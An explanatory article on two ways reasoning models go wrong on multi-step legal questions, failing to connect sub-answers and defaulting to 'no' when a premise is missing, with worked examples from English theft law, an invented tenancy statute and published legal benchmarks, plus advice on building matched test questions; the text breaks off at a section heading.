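# How reasoning models fail on multi-step legal questions: unconnected sub-answers and a default "no"

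## What a multi-step legal question asks of a reasoning model

Many legal questions require more than one rule to answer. Whether a driver must pay for an accident depends on smaller questions, called sub-issues: whether the driver was careless, whether the carelessness caused the injury, and whether a defence applies. The law on these sub-issues may come partly from a statute and partly from earlier court decisions. A multi-step legal question is one that a lawyer can answer only by settling the sub-issues and combining the results.

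Researchers and lawyers now ask multi-step legal questions of reasoning models, language models that write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The models can go wrong by settling each sub-issue separately and missing what connects them, or by answering "no" because the text they are given lacks a fact or rule needed to answer. Both errors resemble good legal work, because lawyers break questions into parts and courts sometimes treat missing information as a "no".

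For *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), legal experts marked the disputed issues in 430 Chinese civil cases. They found 1,303, about three per case and never more than seven. A full answer usually takes more steps than there are disputed issues, because the parties dispute only some of the points a court has to settle, and a single issue may depend on several provisions.

### Elements, exceptions and definitions

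The English law of theft shows how lawmakers build a rule. Under section 1 of the *Theft Act 1968*, a thief is someone who dishonestly appropriates property that belongs to another person, intending to deprive that person of it permanently. The rule has five elements, and all five must be present:

theft = dishonesty ∧ appropriation ∧ property ∧ belonging to another ∧ intention to deprive permanently

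The sign ∧ means "and". If one element is false, the answer is "no", whatever the others are. For example, a man who takes a bicycle for an afternoon and means to bring it back has not stolen it, even if the facts don't say who owns it. If four elements are true and the fifth is unknown, the answer is unknown. A missing fact therefore leaves the question open only if no other element is false.

Sections 2 to 6, rather than section 1, define the five elements, and their definitions differ from everyday usage. Under section 2, for instance, someone who keeps a lost ring is not dishonest if they believe that reasonable steps would not reveal the owner. This rule does not apply to someone who received the ring as a trustee or as the representative of a person who has died.

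Legal exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Section 4 treats almost everything as property, but nobody can steal land or the things that form part of it, except that a person who is not in possession of the land can steal part of it by severing that part. Someone who picks wild mushrooms on another's land, however, does not steal them unless the picking is for reward, sale or another commercial purpose. Each exception reverses the answer, so a reader who stops before the last one that applies gets the wrong answer.

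Two provisions are linked when one determines how the other applies, and a hop is a step of inference from one source or result to the next. The links in the mushroom rule are all within a single section. Links between statutes are harder to follow. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that legislators save text by making a special law incorporate provisions from a general one, sometimes with modifications and sometimes only "where applicable". One special law may incorporate provisions from several general laws. The reader also has to find the version of the law that was in force when the events happened and check whether a higher-ranking source, such as a constitution, overrides it.

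### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

Law students learn to work through a problem in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for language models, bases its classification of tasks on these steps. It describes them as spotting the legal question that the facts raise, recalling the rule that governs it, working out how the relevant facts bear on the rule, and stating the legal outcome.

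Suppose a woman enters a neighbour's wood, against the neighbour's express wishes, and picks a basket of wild chanterelles to sell to a restaurant. The issue is whether she has stolen them. The rule is section 1, together with section 4(3) on wild mushrooms and its definition of "mushroom", which includes any fungus. In the application, section 4(3) covers the chanterelles because they are fungi and grew wild, but it doesn't protect her because she picked them for sale. She also knew that the neighbour objected, so she can't have believed she had consent, and she never meant to give the mushrooms back. The conclusion is that she has committed theft, assuming the court finds her dishonest. If her reason for picking the mushrooms were unknown, the analysis would stop halfway through the application.

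This example contains more than one round of IRAC. Whether the chanterelles count as something a person can steal is a section 4 question with its own rule and conclusion, and that conclusion is needed to answer the question under section 1. A student who wrote a perfect paragraph on section 4 but forgot it when turning to section 1 would fail to answer the overall question.

Linna and Linna use IRAC only to arrange their material and warn that real legal argument is far more complicated. IRAC has no separate step for facts, but in a trial the facts determine which rules are relevant and the rules determine which facts matter. Evidence that emerges late can therefore change the applicable law.

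### What a reasoning model does differently

An ordinary language model answers at once unless a user asks it to write out its steps first. Developers train a reasoning model to write out its steps before answering. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), they do so with reinforcement learning, a method in which the model produces many attempts and is trained to favor those that earn a reward. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes a common variant in which a program checks the final answer or the intermediate steps and assigns the reward.

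*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains a known weakness of rewarding only the final answer, which is that one signal has to cover every step in the chain. A chain that reaches a correct "no" for a bad reason then gets the same reward as a sound one. The same text cautions that a long written chain does not guarantee good reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was the first highly capable reasoning model with a public chain of steps, so outsiders could study what such a chain contains. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the model regularly restates the problem, breaks it into parts, works towards a first solution and then reconsiders it, often several times, before answering. Much of this reconsideration repeats earlier reasoning. The first half of the pattern looks much like IRAC. Joining the parts is a separate ability,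 and in visual and physical tasks Marjanović and colleagues saw R1 pick out the right components but fail to combine them. Of two later models they examined, Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 did, but gpt-oss reasoned very differently.

It also matters where a model gets its premises, the rules and facts that its conclusion needs. It may answer from memory, using what it learned in training, or from the statutes, cases, contract clauses and facts supplied with the question. Or it may search a database or the web and add what it finds. Guha and colleagues test the recall of rules separately from their application, because a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Linna and Linna note that the usual search methods can miss a document that matters, because they select passages by similarity of meaning, which differs from legal relevance.

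A rule may therefore be missing because the model forgot it, the search missed it, or the person who wrote the question supplied only an extract. Marjanović and colleagues report that when supplied text contradicts what R1 learned in training, the model usually follows the text. That finding is useful to someone testing a model on an invented or amended statute, but it doesn't settle what a model will do when the text contains nothing on the point.

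### What silence can mean

Suppose John has to pay £3 and the records contain no entry for the payment. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), which is about representing legal rules in a form computers can process, uses this case to explain the open-world reading, on which nobody knows whether John paid. A closed-world reading treats anything missing from the records as false, so on that reading he did not pay.

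The two readings differ only where the text implies neither a statement nor its opposite:

| What follows from the text | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | Yes | Yes |
| The opposite of the statement | No | No |
| Neither | No | Unknown |

Computer scientists use both closed-world and open-world readings. *ProofWriter* (2020), a system for reasoning over short sets of facts and rules written in English, comes with problems of each kind. In the closed-world version, any fact the reader cannot prove counts as false, while the open-world version adds "Unknown" as a third value. Either reading can be valid, so the reader has to know which one applies.

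A closed-world reading can nevertheless fail on ordinary legal drafting. The paper that first described the two assumptions, quoted in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024), warns that closed-world answers may contradict each other. For example, if a lease requires either the landlord or the tenant to insure the building, without specifying which, nobody can prove from it that the landlord must insure or that the tenant must. The closed-world answer to each question is therefore "no", and together the two answers contradict the lease. This problem cannot arise in a text made up only of plain facts and if-then rules that each have a single positive conclusion, but few contracts are written that way.

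A closed-world reading treats unstated facts as false, but this can push the answer to the main question towards "yes". If the facts do not mention any belief that would excuse someone for taking a ring, a closed-world reader assumes that the taker had no such belief and leans towards "yes, this is theft".

### Where the law turns silence into "no"

A judge has to decide the case even when the evidence is thin, as Linna and Linna stress. The burden of proof makes this possible by fixing in advance which party loses if a fact remains unproved. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case about alleged abuse within a family, Lord Hoffmann described the result as a binary system with only the values 0 and 1. If the party with the burden fails to prove the fact, the fact's value is 0 and the court treats it as not having happened.

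The case of the Popi M, a ship that sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean, illustrates this mechanism. *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (2023), a speech by Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court, recounts the case. The ship's owners claimed on their insurance and suggested that a submarine had struck it. The insurers blamed worn plating, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge found the submarine improbable and the insurers' account close to impossible, and so felt bound to accept the submarine explanation. The House of Lords reversed the decision because the judge had overlooked the option of finding that the owners had not proved their case.

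So nobody can tell whether a submarine sank the Popi M, but the insurers still do not have to pay. "Cannot be decided" would be the right answer only to the question about the submarine. Leggatt adds that evidence this poor is rare, and Baroness Hale said in *In re B* that judges can generally make up their minds without relying on the burden of proof. Courts rely on it as a last resort after weighing the evidence, so a reader who has not weighed the evidence has little justification for relying on it.

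In criminal law, the answer to "is this a crime?" also defaults to "no" if no offence covers what someone did, and a court may not stretch a similar offence to fit. Section 1 of the German Criminal Code, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Nullum crimen sine lege*, allows punishment only if the law had established criminal liability before the act. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) compares this principle, and the verdict of "not guilty" where proof fails, with the closed-world assumption. However, the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) explains that "law" here includes court decisions, and that an offence need not appear in a statute. Someone working from an extract therefore cannot conclude that no offence exists just because the supplied Act does not contain one.

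Some lists are closed as well. Article 6(1) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held on 1 August 2022, in case C-184/20, that this list is exhaustive, and the law firm activeMind.legal reports that the court took the same view in December 2023. Processing that fits none of the grounds is therefore unlawful, and "no" is the correct answer to whether it is allowed. But if nobody has stated whether a customer consented, the fact that the list is exhaustive does not settle whether they did.

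Linna and Linna point out that readers cannot always tell whether a list is exhaustive. The answer can depend on a single word. The Theft Act defines "tenancy" with the word "means", which suggests a complete definition, and "property" with the word "includes", which leaves room for more.

### Where silence means something else

The burden of proof can also make "yes" the correct answer when evidence is missing. In an example from *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), doctors are liable for harm to a patient unless they show that they were not negligent. If it remains uncertain whether the doctor followed the guidelines, the doctor is liable. In the paper's companion example, a woman has shot a robber and may have acted in self-defence. The prosecution must show that she did not, so uncertainty leads to an acquittal. According to *The harm that judges do* (2020), English courts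 at the time similarly presumed that a computer had worked reliably until the objecting party produced some evidence that it had not.

The supplied statute often does not specify who bears the burden of proof. In Schaffer v. Weast, parents challenged a school's programme for their child under a US special education law that did not settle the question. In the passage reprinted in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005), the Supreme Court started from the ordinary default that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims, while acknowledging that it has exceptions. This default decided the case but came from outside the statute, so a model given only the statute would have to know it from training or look it up.

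Burdens of proof concern facts. LAG, a British legal publisher, quotes Mr Justice Holman's view that it is unhelpful to speak of a burden once the facts are established, because the remaining task is to analyse the law correctly. Many disputed issues therefore fall outside the default. In the Chinese cases that Xie and colleagues studied, the experts classed about 81% of the disputed issues as issues of law and 11% as issues of fact. If a supplied text omits the section that defines a key term, someone has to find that section, because no party "loses" on the definition.

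Sometimes the law itself has a gap. According to Linna and Linna, civil courts then reason by analogy from related provisions, draw on general principles or, in some cases, dismiss the claim. Dismissal is easiest to justify when the claimant wants the court to impose an obligation that no clear rule supports, and "no" is again a reasonable answer there. But a court reaches that answer after looking through the law of the whole field, which a model with four sections of one Act in its prompt has not done.

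## Recognising the two failures in a model's answer

A small invented example is enough to show both failures. Suppose a city has a tenancy law with three provisions:

- Section 2: a "protected report" is a written complaint to an enforcement body.
- Section 10: a landlord may not give notice to end a tenancy within 180 days after the tenant makes a protected report.
- Regulation 4: the City Housing Board is an enforcement body.

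A tenant complains to the City Housing Board in writing on 1 March. On 1 June, 92 days later, the landlord gives the tenant notice. Does section 10 bar the notice?

The answer is yes. Regulation 4 makes the Board an enforcement body, so the tenant's written complaint to it is a protected report under section 2. The notice came 92 days later, within the 180 days, so section 10 bars it. A reader can check the dates at any point, but the other steps depend on one another. Section 10 uses a term that section 2 defines, and that definition uses a term that regulation 4 applies to the Board.

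### Fragmented analysis

Fragmented analysis means treating sub-issues one by one without carrying the result of one into another. A fragmented answer to the tenancy question might read:

> Section 10 bars a landlord from giving notice within 180 days of a protected report. The landlord gave notice 92 days after the complaint, which is within that period. Section 2 defines a protected report as a written complaint to an enforcement body, and the tenant did complain in writing. Regulation 4 makes the City Housing Board an enforcement body. However, the tenant only complained to the Board about the condition of the flat and did not make a protected report. Section 10 therefore does not bar the notice. The answer is no.

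This answer covers all three provisions, and every sentence before "However" is true. But it doesn't connect regulation 4 to section 2 by stating that this complaint was a protected report because the Board is an enforcement body. As a result, the finding about the Board doesn't affect the rest of the answer.

A reader can spot unconnected sub-answers by listing the intermediate conclusions that the question requires, then checking whether the answer states each one and uses it in a later step. Some answers state an intermediate conclusion correctly and then ignore it. An issue tree, which breaks the question into sub-issues and gives the correct conclusion for each, makes this check systematic.

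A reader without such a list can easily miss the problem. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 850 tasks from Chinese legal practice, gives an example about a couple who kept living together after their divorce and then won a lottery prize. A model's analysis of who owned the winnings scored 76.5 out of 80 under general marking. With a checklist written for that case, the same analysis scored 49, partly because it left out a relevant provision and an argument about mistake.

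Fragmented analysis can also lead to a wrong "yes". Suppose the tenancy law had a section 11 that lifted the bar for tenants with more than two months' unpaid rent, and this tenant owed three. A model might discuss the unpaid rent under its own heading, leave it out of the conclusion and wrongly answer "yes". A fragmented answer can even be right by accident. If the landlord had waited until December, "no" would be correct, and the answer alone would not show that the reasoning about the complaint was faulty.

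### Default "no"

Now take regulation 4 out of the supplied text. Nothing that remains settles whether the Board is an enforcement body, so the correct answer is that the question cannot be decided from this text. A default "no" is a "no" that a model gives because a premise it needs is absent, although the absence does not settle the question:

> The provisions do not list the City Housing Board as an enforcement body. The tenant's complaint was therefore not a protected report, and section 10 does not bar the notice.

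The first sentence is true, but the conclusion after "therefore" doesn't follow from it. The model treats the Board as not being an enforcement body because the text doesn't say that it is one. This is a closed-world reading, in which anything unstated is taken to be false, and nothing in the text justifies it. A good answer would say that the text leaves the Board's status open, and that section 10 bars the notice if the Board is an enforcement body but not otherwise.

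In other versions of the example, "no" is correct:

| Version | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, notice on 1 June | Yes | The complaint was a protected report and the notice came 92 days later |
| Without regulation 4 | Cannot be decided | The text leaves the Board's status open |
| Regulation 4 gives a complete list of enforcement bodies, without the Board | No | The complaint was not a protected report |
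| Original text, notice on 1 December | No | The notice came 275 days later |

When the text states that a list is complete, the Board's absence from it settles the Board's status. The December date settles the question differently, because the notice then falls outside the 180 days whatever the Board's status. "No" would therefore still be correct for a December notice if regulation 4 were also missing. A model that answered "cannot be decided" in that case would make the opposite mistake, abstaining because it lacked a premise it did not need.

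A "no" therefore proves little by itself. A model that answered "no" to all four versions in the table would be right half the time. Better evidence comes from the reason the model gives and from how its answer responds to changes in the text. Suppose a tester removes regulation 4, which makes the correct answer "cannot be decided", and then adds the sentence "The City Housing Board is not an enforcement body", which makes it "no". A model that answers "no" with equal confidence before and after the addition is treating a fact the text doesn't state as false.

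The same unjustified assumption about the Board produces a "yes" if the tester asks whether section 10 allows the notice. If the tester asks whether the supplied provisions show that section 10 bars the notice, "no" is correct when regulation 4 is missing, because the other provisions do not show this. The burden of proof does not justify a default "no", since the Board's status is a matter of law rather than a disputed fact.

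### When a missed link looks like a missing premise

Suppose regulation 4 is restored, but in a separate document forty pages after the Act. A model reads section 2, finds no list of enforcement bodies there and concludes that the Board is not one. Its answer may match the default "no" above word for word, but here the premise is in the supplied text, and the model has treated it as missing because it is in a different document.

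A tester can ask the model separately whether the City Housing Board is an enforcement body. If the model answers "yes" and cites regulation 4, it can find the premise but did not use it where it was needed. If it answers "no" or "unknown", it probably never found the regulation, which is a problem of reading or search. The tester can also move the text of regulation 4 into section 2. If the answer to the main question then changes to "yes", the model probably made the error because the two sources were separate.

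This distinction affects which remedy to choose. Letting the model answer "cannot be decided" helps when regulation 4 is absent. When the regulation is present, a model that switches from "no" to "cannot be decided" is still wrong and still misses the link.

### Telling the two failures from other errors

Several other errors can also produce a wrong or useless answer to the tenancy question:

| Error | What the answer might contain | How to confirm it |
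|---|---|---|
| Fragmented analysis | Correct findings on each provision, and a conclusion that ignores one of them | The model answers each sub-question correctly on its own |
| Default "no" | "The text does not list the Board, so it is not an enforcement body" | The supplied text leaves the point open |
| Wrong rule recall | "Section 10 protects tenants for 90 days" | The supplied section has a different rule |
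| Invented authority | A "section 12" that exempts complaints to city boards | The source does not exist |
| Misread facts | "The tenant telephoned the Board" | The supplied facts are different |
| Hedging | "The notice may be unlawful, depending on the circumstances" | The answer does not commit to "yes", "no" or "cannot be decided" |
| Refusal | "Please consult a lawyer" | The answer contains no analysis |

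Misread facts are easier to confirm than a missed link, because a reader can compare one sentence of the answer with one sentence of the text. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a "factual hallucination", which a reader can detect from the supplied text alone, from a "misinterpretation", which a reader needs an expert's answer to detect. Like a misinterpretation, a missed link is harder to detect from the text alone, since every sentence may match its source.

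Wrong recall is also distinct from invention. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1 to recite articles of Chinese law. The model had confused the article with another in 73% of them and made up the content in 17%.

When a model recalls a rule wrongly, it can look as if it failed to connect its sub-answers. *LEXAM*, a test built from 340 Swiss law exams by Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), includes a question about whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act determines the validity of an arbitration clause. The contract is between two Swiss parties and a French one, but only the two Swiss parties are in dispute. According to the reference answer, the Act does not apply, because Article 176 requires at least one party from outside Switzerland and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court counts only the parties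 to the proceedings.

A model answered that the Act applies. It never connected the parties' home countries to the rule, which resembles fragmented analysis. But it had relied on Article 193 instead of Article 176, so it lacked the right rule to connect them to. Fan and colleagues use the same question to illustrate another error, answering a question that nobody asked. Models explained which law governs the clause instead of whether the Act applies. When errors occur together like this, the earliest often explains the others.

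Hedging is easy to confuse with abstention because both avoid a plain "yes" or "no". An abstention is a definite answer that the text leaves the question open, and a good one specifies the missing premise. A hedge such as "The notice may be unlawful, depending on the circumstances" doesn't specify one, and a model could give that answer to all four versions of the tenancy question.

### Published categories close to fragmented analysis

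Published taxonomies do not divide legal errors into fragmented analysis and the default "no", so a reader who wants to know how common the two failures are has to work out which published category each would fall into.

The closest name for unconnected sub-answers is "cross-reference failure", one of nine error types that Le (2026) developed for Vietnamese law in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*. An answer has this error when it leaves out information from an article that the law refers to. Le asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to explain 60 articles to a layperson and give an example for each. Two law students independently coded each of the 480 explanations, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Differences were resolved in a group session.

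The category is only a partial match. Le's prompt supplied the article to be explained, so a model generally had to know the other article from training. In the tenancy example, the model would see only section 10 and have to know section 2. A cross-reference failure may therefore be a gap in knowledge rather than a missed link. The category also covers what an explanation leaves out, whether or not the omission changes a legal conclusion. Examples that reach the wrong legal result fall under a separate category, "incorrect example", which was among the most common errors.

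Mishra and colleagues supplied the relevant law with every question, which is closer to the tenancy example. Their questions came from a student guide to US civil procedure. Four annotators coded each step and conclusion in 120 answers from four models, all to the same 30 multiple-choice questions. Of the 537 steps, 115 contained a misinterpretation, 8 a factual hallucination and 8 an irrelevant premise.

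However, "misinterpretation" covers six different problems, including misunderstanding a rule, applying it incompletely and omitting part of the supplied text. A missed link can also be classed as misinterpretation, as in a question about Marla, who has left Montana for a two-year course in Denver and has no definite plans afterwards. Her legal home is Denver if she lives there and intends to stay "indefinitely", and under the supplied law open-ended plans meet that test. Many models answered Montana because the course lasts only two years. They had the definition but did not apply it to the facts, much as a model might read section 2 and still use the everyday meaning of "report". The taxonomy treats getting Marla's intention wrong as a misinterpretation.

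The fragmented tenancy answer might instead count as a "wrong conclusion from incomplete premises", which the annotators found in 11 of the 120 answers. Another 59 answers reached a wrong conclusion from false premises. The "incomplete" category also includes wrong conclusions from sufficient premises. Mishra and colleagues argue that the two cases are essentially the same, because either a premise was missing or the model failed to state an important one. But the difference matters for diagnosing fragmented analysis, because an answer that never mentions regulation 4 has a different problem from one that mentions it and then ignores it. The count of 11 does not separate the two.

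This study's evidence has other limits. The annotators agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.82, but on only ten answers from one small model. None of the models in the study was a reasoning model. The automatic marker that Mishra and colleagues built to cover more answers cannot distinguish a correct conclusion with incomplete premises from a fully supported one, so it would miss fragmented answers that are right by accident.

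Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, tested newer systems on German law and assessed the analysis separately from the result. Twelve systems answered 531 short yes/no questions, and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, also scored all the answers, including its own. Of 6,365 answers, 1,541 had the wrong "yes" or "no". In 222 of these, about one in seven, the scoring model had rated the application of the law to the facts as sound.

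The strongest commercial systems made fewer mistakes than the open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, but a larger share of their mistakes came after an analysis that looked right. The commercial systems gave the wrong "yes" or "no" in 19.1% of their answers. In 4.4% of their answers they did so despite sound analysis, which is nearly a quarter of their mistakes. For the open-weight systems, the figures were 26.7% and 2.8%, or about a tenth.

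Nagl and colleagues call this a failure of consistency rather than reasoning, because the stated answer does not follow from the model's own analysis. That description fits the tenancy answer above, but the 222 cases may also have other causes. The required format put "yes" or "no" before the explanation, so a system could commit to an answer before writing out its reasons. Human graders checked the scoring model on 45 longer exam solutions, not on these short questions. In the journal's exam cases, where systems wrote full solutions, wrong results with sound analysis were very rare, at 16 of 6,959. Long answers with shallow analysis were much more common, at 992.

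### Published categories close to a default "no"

One of DeepSeek-R1's errors comes close to both failures. Yu and colleagues gave the model the claims and defences in Chinese cases and asked it to pick the disputed issues from a numbered list. In one case, a party wanted an equal division of common property, which raises two issues, whether the property is common and how to divide it. R1 chose only the second. It had considered the first but dropped it because there was "no mention of a dispute over the nature of the property".

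Yu and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of legal knowledge, and they may be right. But in its written reasoning, R1 also treats an unstated issue as absent and misses that the division depends on what the property is. In the sample of 30 wrong answers on this task, 67% were completely off target. The answers were grouped by how far they strayed from the correct list, so the breakdown does not show how often this kind of reasoning caused the error.

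Two of their other tasks, both in English, required a "yes" or "no", and the errors in neither task leaned clearly towards "no". In one, R1 had to decide whether a court case supports a legal statement. It got 23 of 108 questions wrong. About 13 of those errors (57%) were a "yes" where the answer was "no", and with so few errors, a split of 13 to 10 could easily be chance. In the other task, on the ethics rules for judges in New York, the errors were split almost evenly between wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers.

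One answer in the court-case task defaults to "yes" even though it identifies a missing premise. R1 wrote that it did not have the full text of *Lovern v. Edwards*, relied on what it took to be common knowledge about the case and settled on "likely Yes". However, the question never included the case text, and R1 may have guessed from a vague memory of the case. The result might differ for an invented statute, which a model could not have seen in training.

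A test's format can also make a default "no" hard to detect. Nagl and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no", so a system could not abstain even if it found a gap. About half the correct answers were "yes", so always answering "no" would score only 48%. The systems scored between 69% and 83%, but accuracy alone does not show whether most of their errors were wrong "no" answers.

Fan and colleagues told models to point out when a question referred to a case whose text was missing. They describe six common failures, which they identified by reading answers, but give no counts. Failing to point out a missing case is not one of the six, although "overconfident but shallow" reasoning might include it.

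In Shi and colleagues' consultation tasks, a client's story deliberately omits decisive facts, and the model earns marks for asking about them. In the tenancy example, the client might mention complaining to the Board without saying whether the complaint was in writing. A model that asks whether it was has recognised that the answer depends on that fact. Asking needs a separate mark from the final answer, because a model could ask the right question and still conclude that section 10 does not bar the notice.

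## Building test questions that expose the failures

Researchers built most published tests for other purposes, so testers who want to measure fragmented analysis or the default "no" usually have to write new questions or adapt old ones. Questions that test whether a model connects its sub-answers must require more than one source. For questions about missing premises, the tester must know exactly what the text leaves out.

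### Make sure that no single source suffices

If a question includes three provisions but requires only one, a model can still answer it correctly without connecting them, so the question doesn't test for fragmented analysis.

*KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic check for this. KoBLEX is a set of 226 questions on Korean statutes, each with the provisions that answer it. GPT-4o drafted each question by starting from one that a single provision answers, then adding provisions one at a time and expanding the question to cover each. The team then showed GPT-4o each question with only some of its provisions and asked whether these were enough for a complete answer. For a question with provisions A, B and C, that means trying A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. If any of these sets was enough, the team discarded the question.

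Most of the drafts that were meant to need several provisions failed:

| Hops | Drafts | Passed the check | In the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 677 | 164 (24%) | 125 |
| 3 | 1,353 | 58 (4%) | 46 |
| 4 | 357 | 4 (1%) | 0 |

A tester who asks a language model for three-hop questions and uses them without checking them will get mostly questions that need fewer hops. GPT-4o may have misjudged some drafts, but legal experts checked the ones that passed GPT-4o's screening. Three of them marked which provisions each question needed, and a question stayed in the set only if at least two found every provision necessary.

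The check shows that an answer needs every provision, but not that the provisions depend on one another. This gap matters when testing for fragmented analysis. Two KoBLEX questions illustrate the difference.

In the first, person B forges an official document and person A uses it to look for a job. Article 225 of the Criminal Act punishes forgery with up to ten years in prison. Article 229 gives anyone who uses a forged document the penalty for forging it. The two articles are linked because working out A's maximum sentence requires both.

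The second asks how a polling agency registers, what the authority must do with the application, and what happens afterwards to information about the agency. Answering it requires three consecutive paragraphs of the Public Official Election Act, but none of the three answers affects the others, so a model that treats every sub-issue separately could get full marks.

A second check that would catch such questions is to change one intermediate result and see whether the correct final answer changes. If forgery carried five years instead of ten, A's maximum would also fall to five. Giving the authority 14 days instead of seven to register the agency would not change the other two answers.

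Questions with the answer "no" need extra care, because one missing element is enough for a "no" and a single source may reveal it. Such a question tests whether a model can link sources only if the model has to combine them to find that the element is missing. In the tenancy example, the "no" version with the complete list of enforcement bodies meets this condition, but the "no" version with the December notice does not.

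### Write matched versions that differ by one premise

The most direct test for a default "no" is to delete a premise that the answer needs, such as regulation 4 in the tenancy example, and ask the same question again. Since nothing else has changed, the two answers together reveal more than either one alone:

| Answer with the full text ("yes" is correct) | Answer after the deletion ("cannot be decided" is correct) | Likely explanation |
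|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cannot be decided | The model noticed the gap |
| Yes | No | Default "no" |
| Yes | Yes | The model guessed the premise, remembered it or never used it |
| No | No | A missed link or a general leaning towards "no" |
| Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided | The model abstains too readily, or missed the premise both times |

Two more versions strengthen the comparison. In the first, the tester replaces the deleted premise with its opposite, so that "no" becomes correct. In the second, the tester deletes a provision that the answer doesn't need, so the correct answer stays "yes". A model that switches to "cannot be decided" in the second version is reacting to the shorter text rather than to a gap in the argument.

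After a tester deletes a premise, the remaining text may still imply it, for instance because a later section repeats a definition. The deletion may also leave a trace, such as a jump from regulation 3 to regulation 5 or a reference to a missing list. Traces make the gap easier to notice, so the tester should either remove them all or keep them deliberately in an easier version of the question.

Exceptions are poor candidates for deletion. Suppose the tester deletes section 11 of the tenancy law, the exception for unpaid rent. Unless section 10 still contains words such as "subject to section 11", the question doesn't stay open, because the remaining provisions give a plain "yes" with no sign of an exception.

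The wording of a question can also reveal that a fact is missing. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, present 1,915 examples on Canadian federal law. In 334 of them, the scenario leaves out a fact that the outcome depends on. To avoid giving this away, they instructed the language model that wrote the questions not to reveal that anything was missing. This rule allows "Determine whether the Minister's direction is valid and enforceable against Arthur" but not a question that asks which critical fact is missing.

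At least two lawyers should then independently label each version "yes", "no" or "cannot be decided". Their labels are needed because deleting a premise doesn't always leave the question open. A closed list or a burden of proof may make the answer "no". Each lawyer should see only one version of a question, since comparing two would reveal the deletion. A lawyer who chooses "cannot be decided" should also write down what is missing, so that the tester can use it to mark abstentions. If the lawyers disagree, the tester should rewrite the question or drop it.

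GRACE lacks this safeguard. Xu and colleagues had another language model audit a sample, partly to find "uncertainty" questions whose facts do settle the outcome. They asked a Canadian legal expert to review some examples, but the expert did not finish in time. Some of the 334 questions may therefore have a definite answer. The questions also have no matched versions with the missing fact restored, so a model could answer wrongly because of the missing fact or because the statute is hard.

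### Balance the answers at every number of hops

If most correct answers in a test are "no", a model that always says "no" looks competent. Balancing the test as a whole is not enough. The following invented test has 100 questions with each answer and 100 at each number of hops:

| Hops | "Yes" | "No" | "Cannot be decided" | Score for always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% |
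| 2 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50% |

Always answering "no" scores 33% overall, the same as chance, but the score rises with the number of hops because "no" is correct more often on longer chains. This makes the model look better at longer chains than it is. A model that says "no" more often as questions get harder would also benefit, and its accuracy would hide the failure that the test is meant to expose. If every row has equal numbers of the three answers, any constant answer scores 33% at every number of hops.

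Each original question can be written in three matched versions, whose answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be decided", with about the same number of hops. This also reduces the number of drafts needed. Lee and colleagues got 46 three-hop questions from 1,353 drafts. At that rate, 120 separate three-hop questions would take about 3,500 drafts, while 40 originals with three versions each would take about 1,200.

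If every original has the answer "yes", a model can still score well by treating a complete text as a sign of "yes". Some originals should therefore have the answer "no", and some questions should ask whether the law allows the notice rather than bars it.

### Say whether outside law counts

The correct answer after a deletion depends partly on the instructions. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, a study of US tax law, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) told models to treat the statute excerpt as "complete and controlling", even where it differed from what the models knew. Under that instruction, a model can correctly conclude that there is no deduction if the excerpt contains no rule granting one.

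The same prompt is less clear about missing facts. It forbids the model to assume any, but it offers no answer for a claim that depends on an unstated fact. The only two options are "Entailment", for a claim that must be true, and "Contradiction", for one that cannot be true.

Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach when they had a model write GRACE's reference answers. Their prompt restricts the model to the supplied Act but does not treat the Act as complete. Before reasoning, the model must state whether the text and facts are sufficient and, if not, name the missing fact, definition, threshold or legal instrument. When a question assigns the model a side to argue, they warn it that "silence creates ambiguity, it does not win the point for you".

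Applied to the tenancy question without regulation 4, the possible instructions lead to different answers:

| Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| These provisions are all the law there is on this question | "No" is defensible, because no provision makes the Board an enforcement body |
| Use only these provisions, which may be incomplete | "Cannot be decided", because the rule on enforcement bodies is missing |
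| Use any law you know | For an invented city, still "cannot be decided"; for a real one, whatever its regulations provide |

If the prompt's only instruction is to use the supplied text, either of the first two rows could apply, because the instruction excludes outside law without explaining what a gap means. Marking "no" as wrong then penalises a reasonable reading. The prompt should also treat law and facts separately, because the provisions can be complete even when the account of what happened is not.

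GRACE's prompt, however, tells the model that some questions are not fully resolvable, so a good result would show only that the model can find a gap when warned to look for one. Users rarely give that warning. Running the same questions with and without the warning would show how much the model depends on it.

### Guard against questions seen in training

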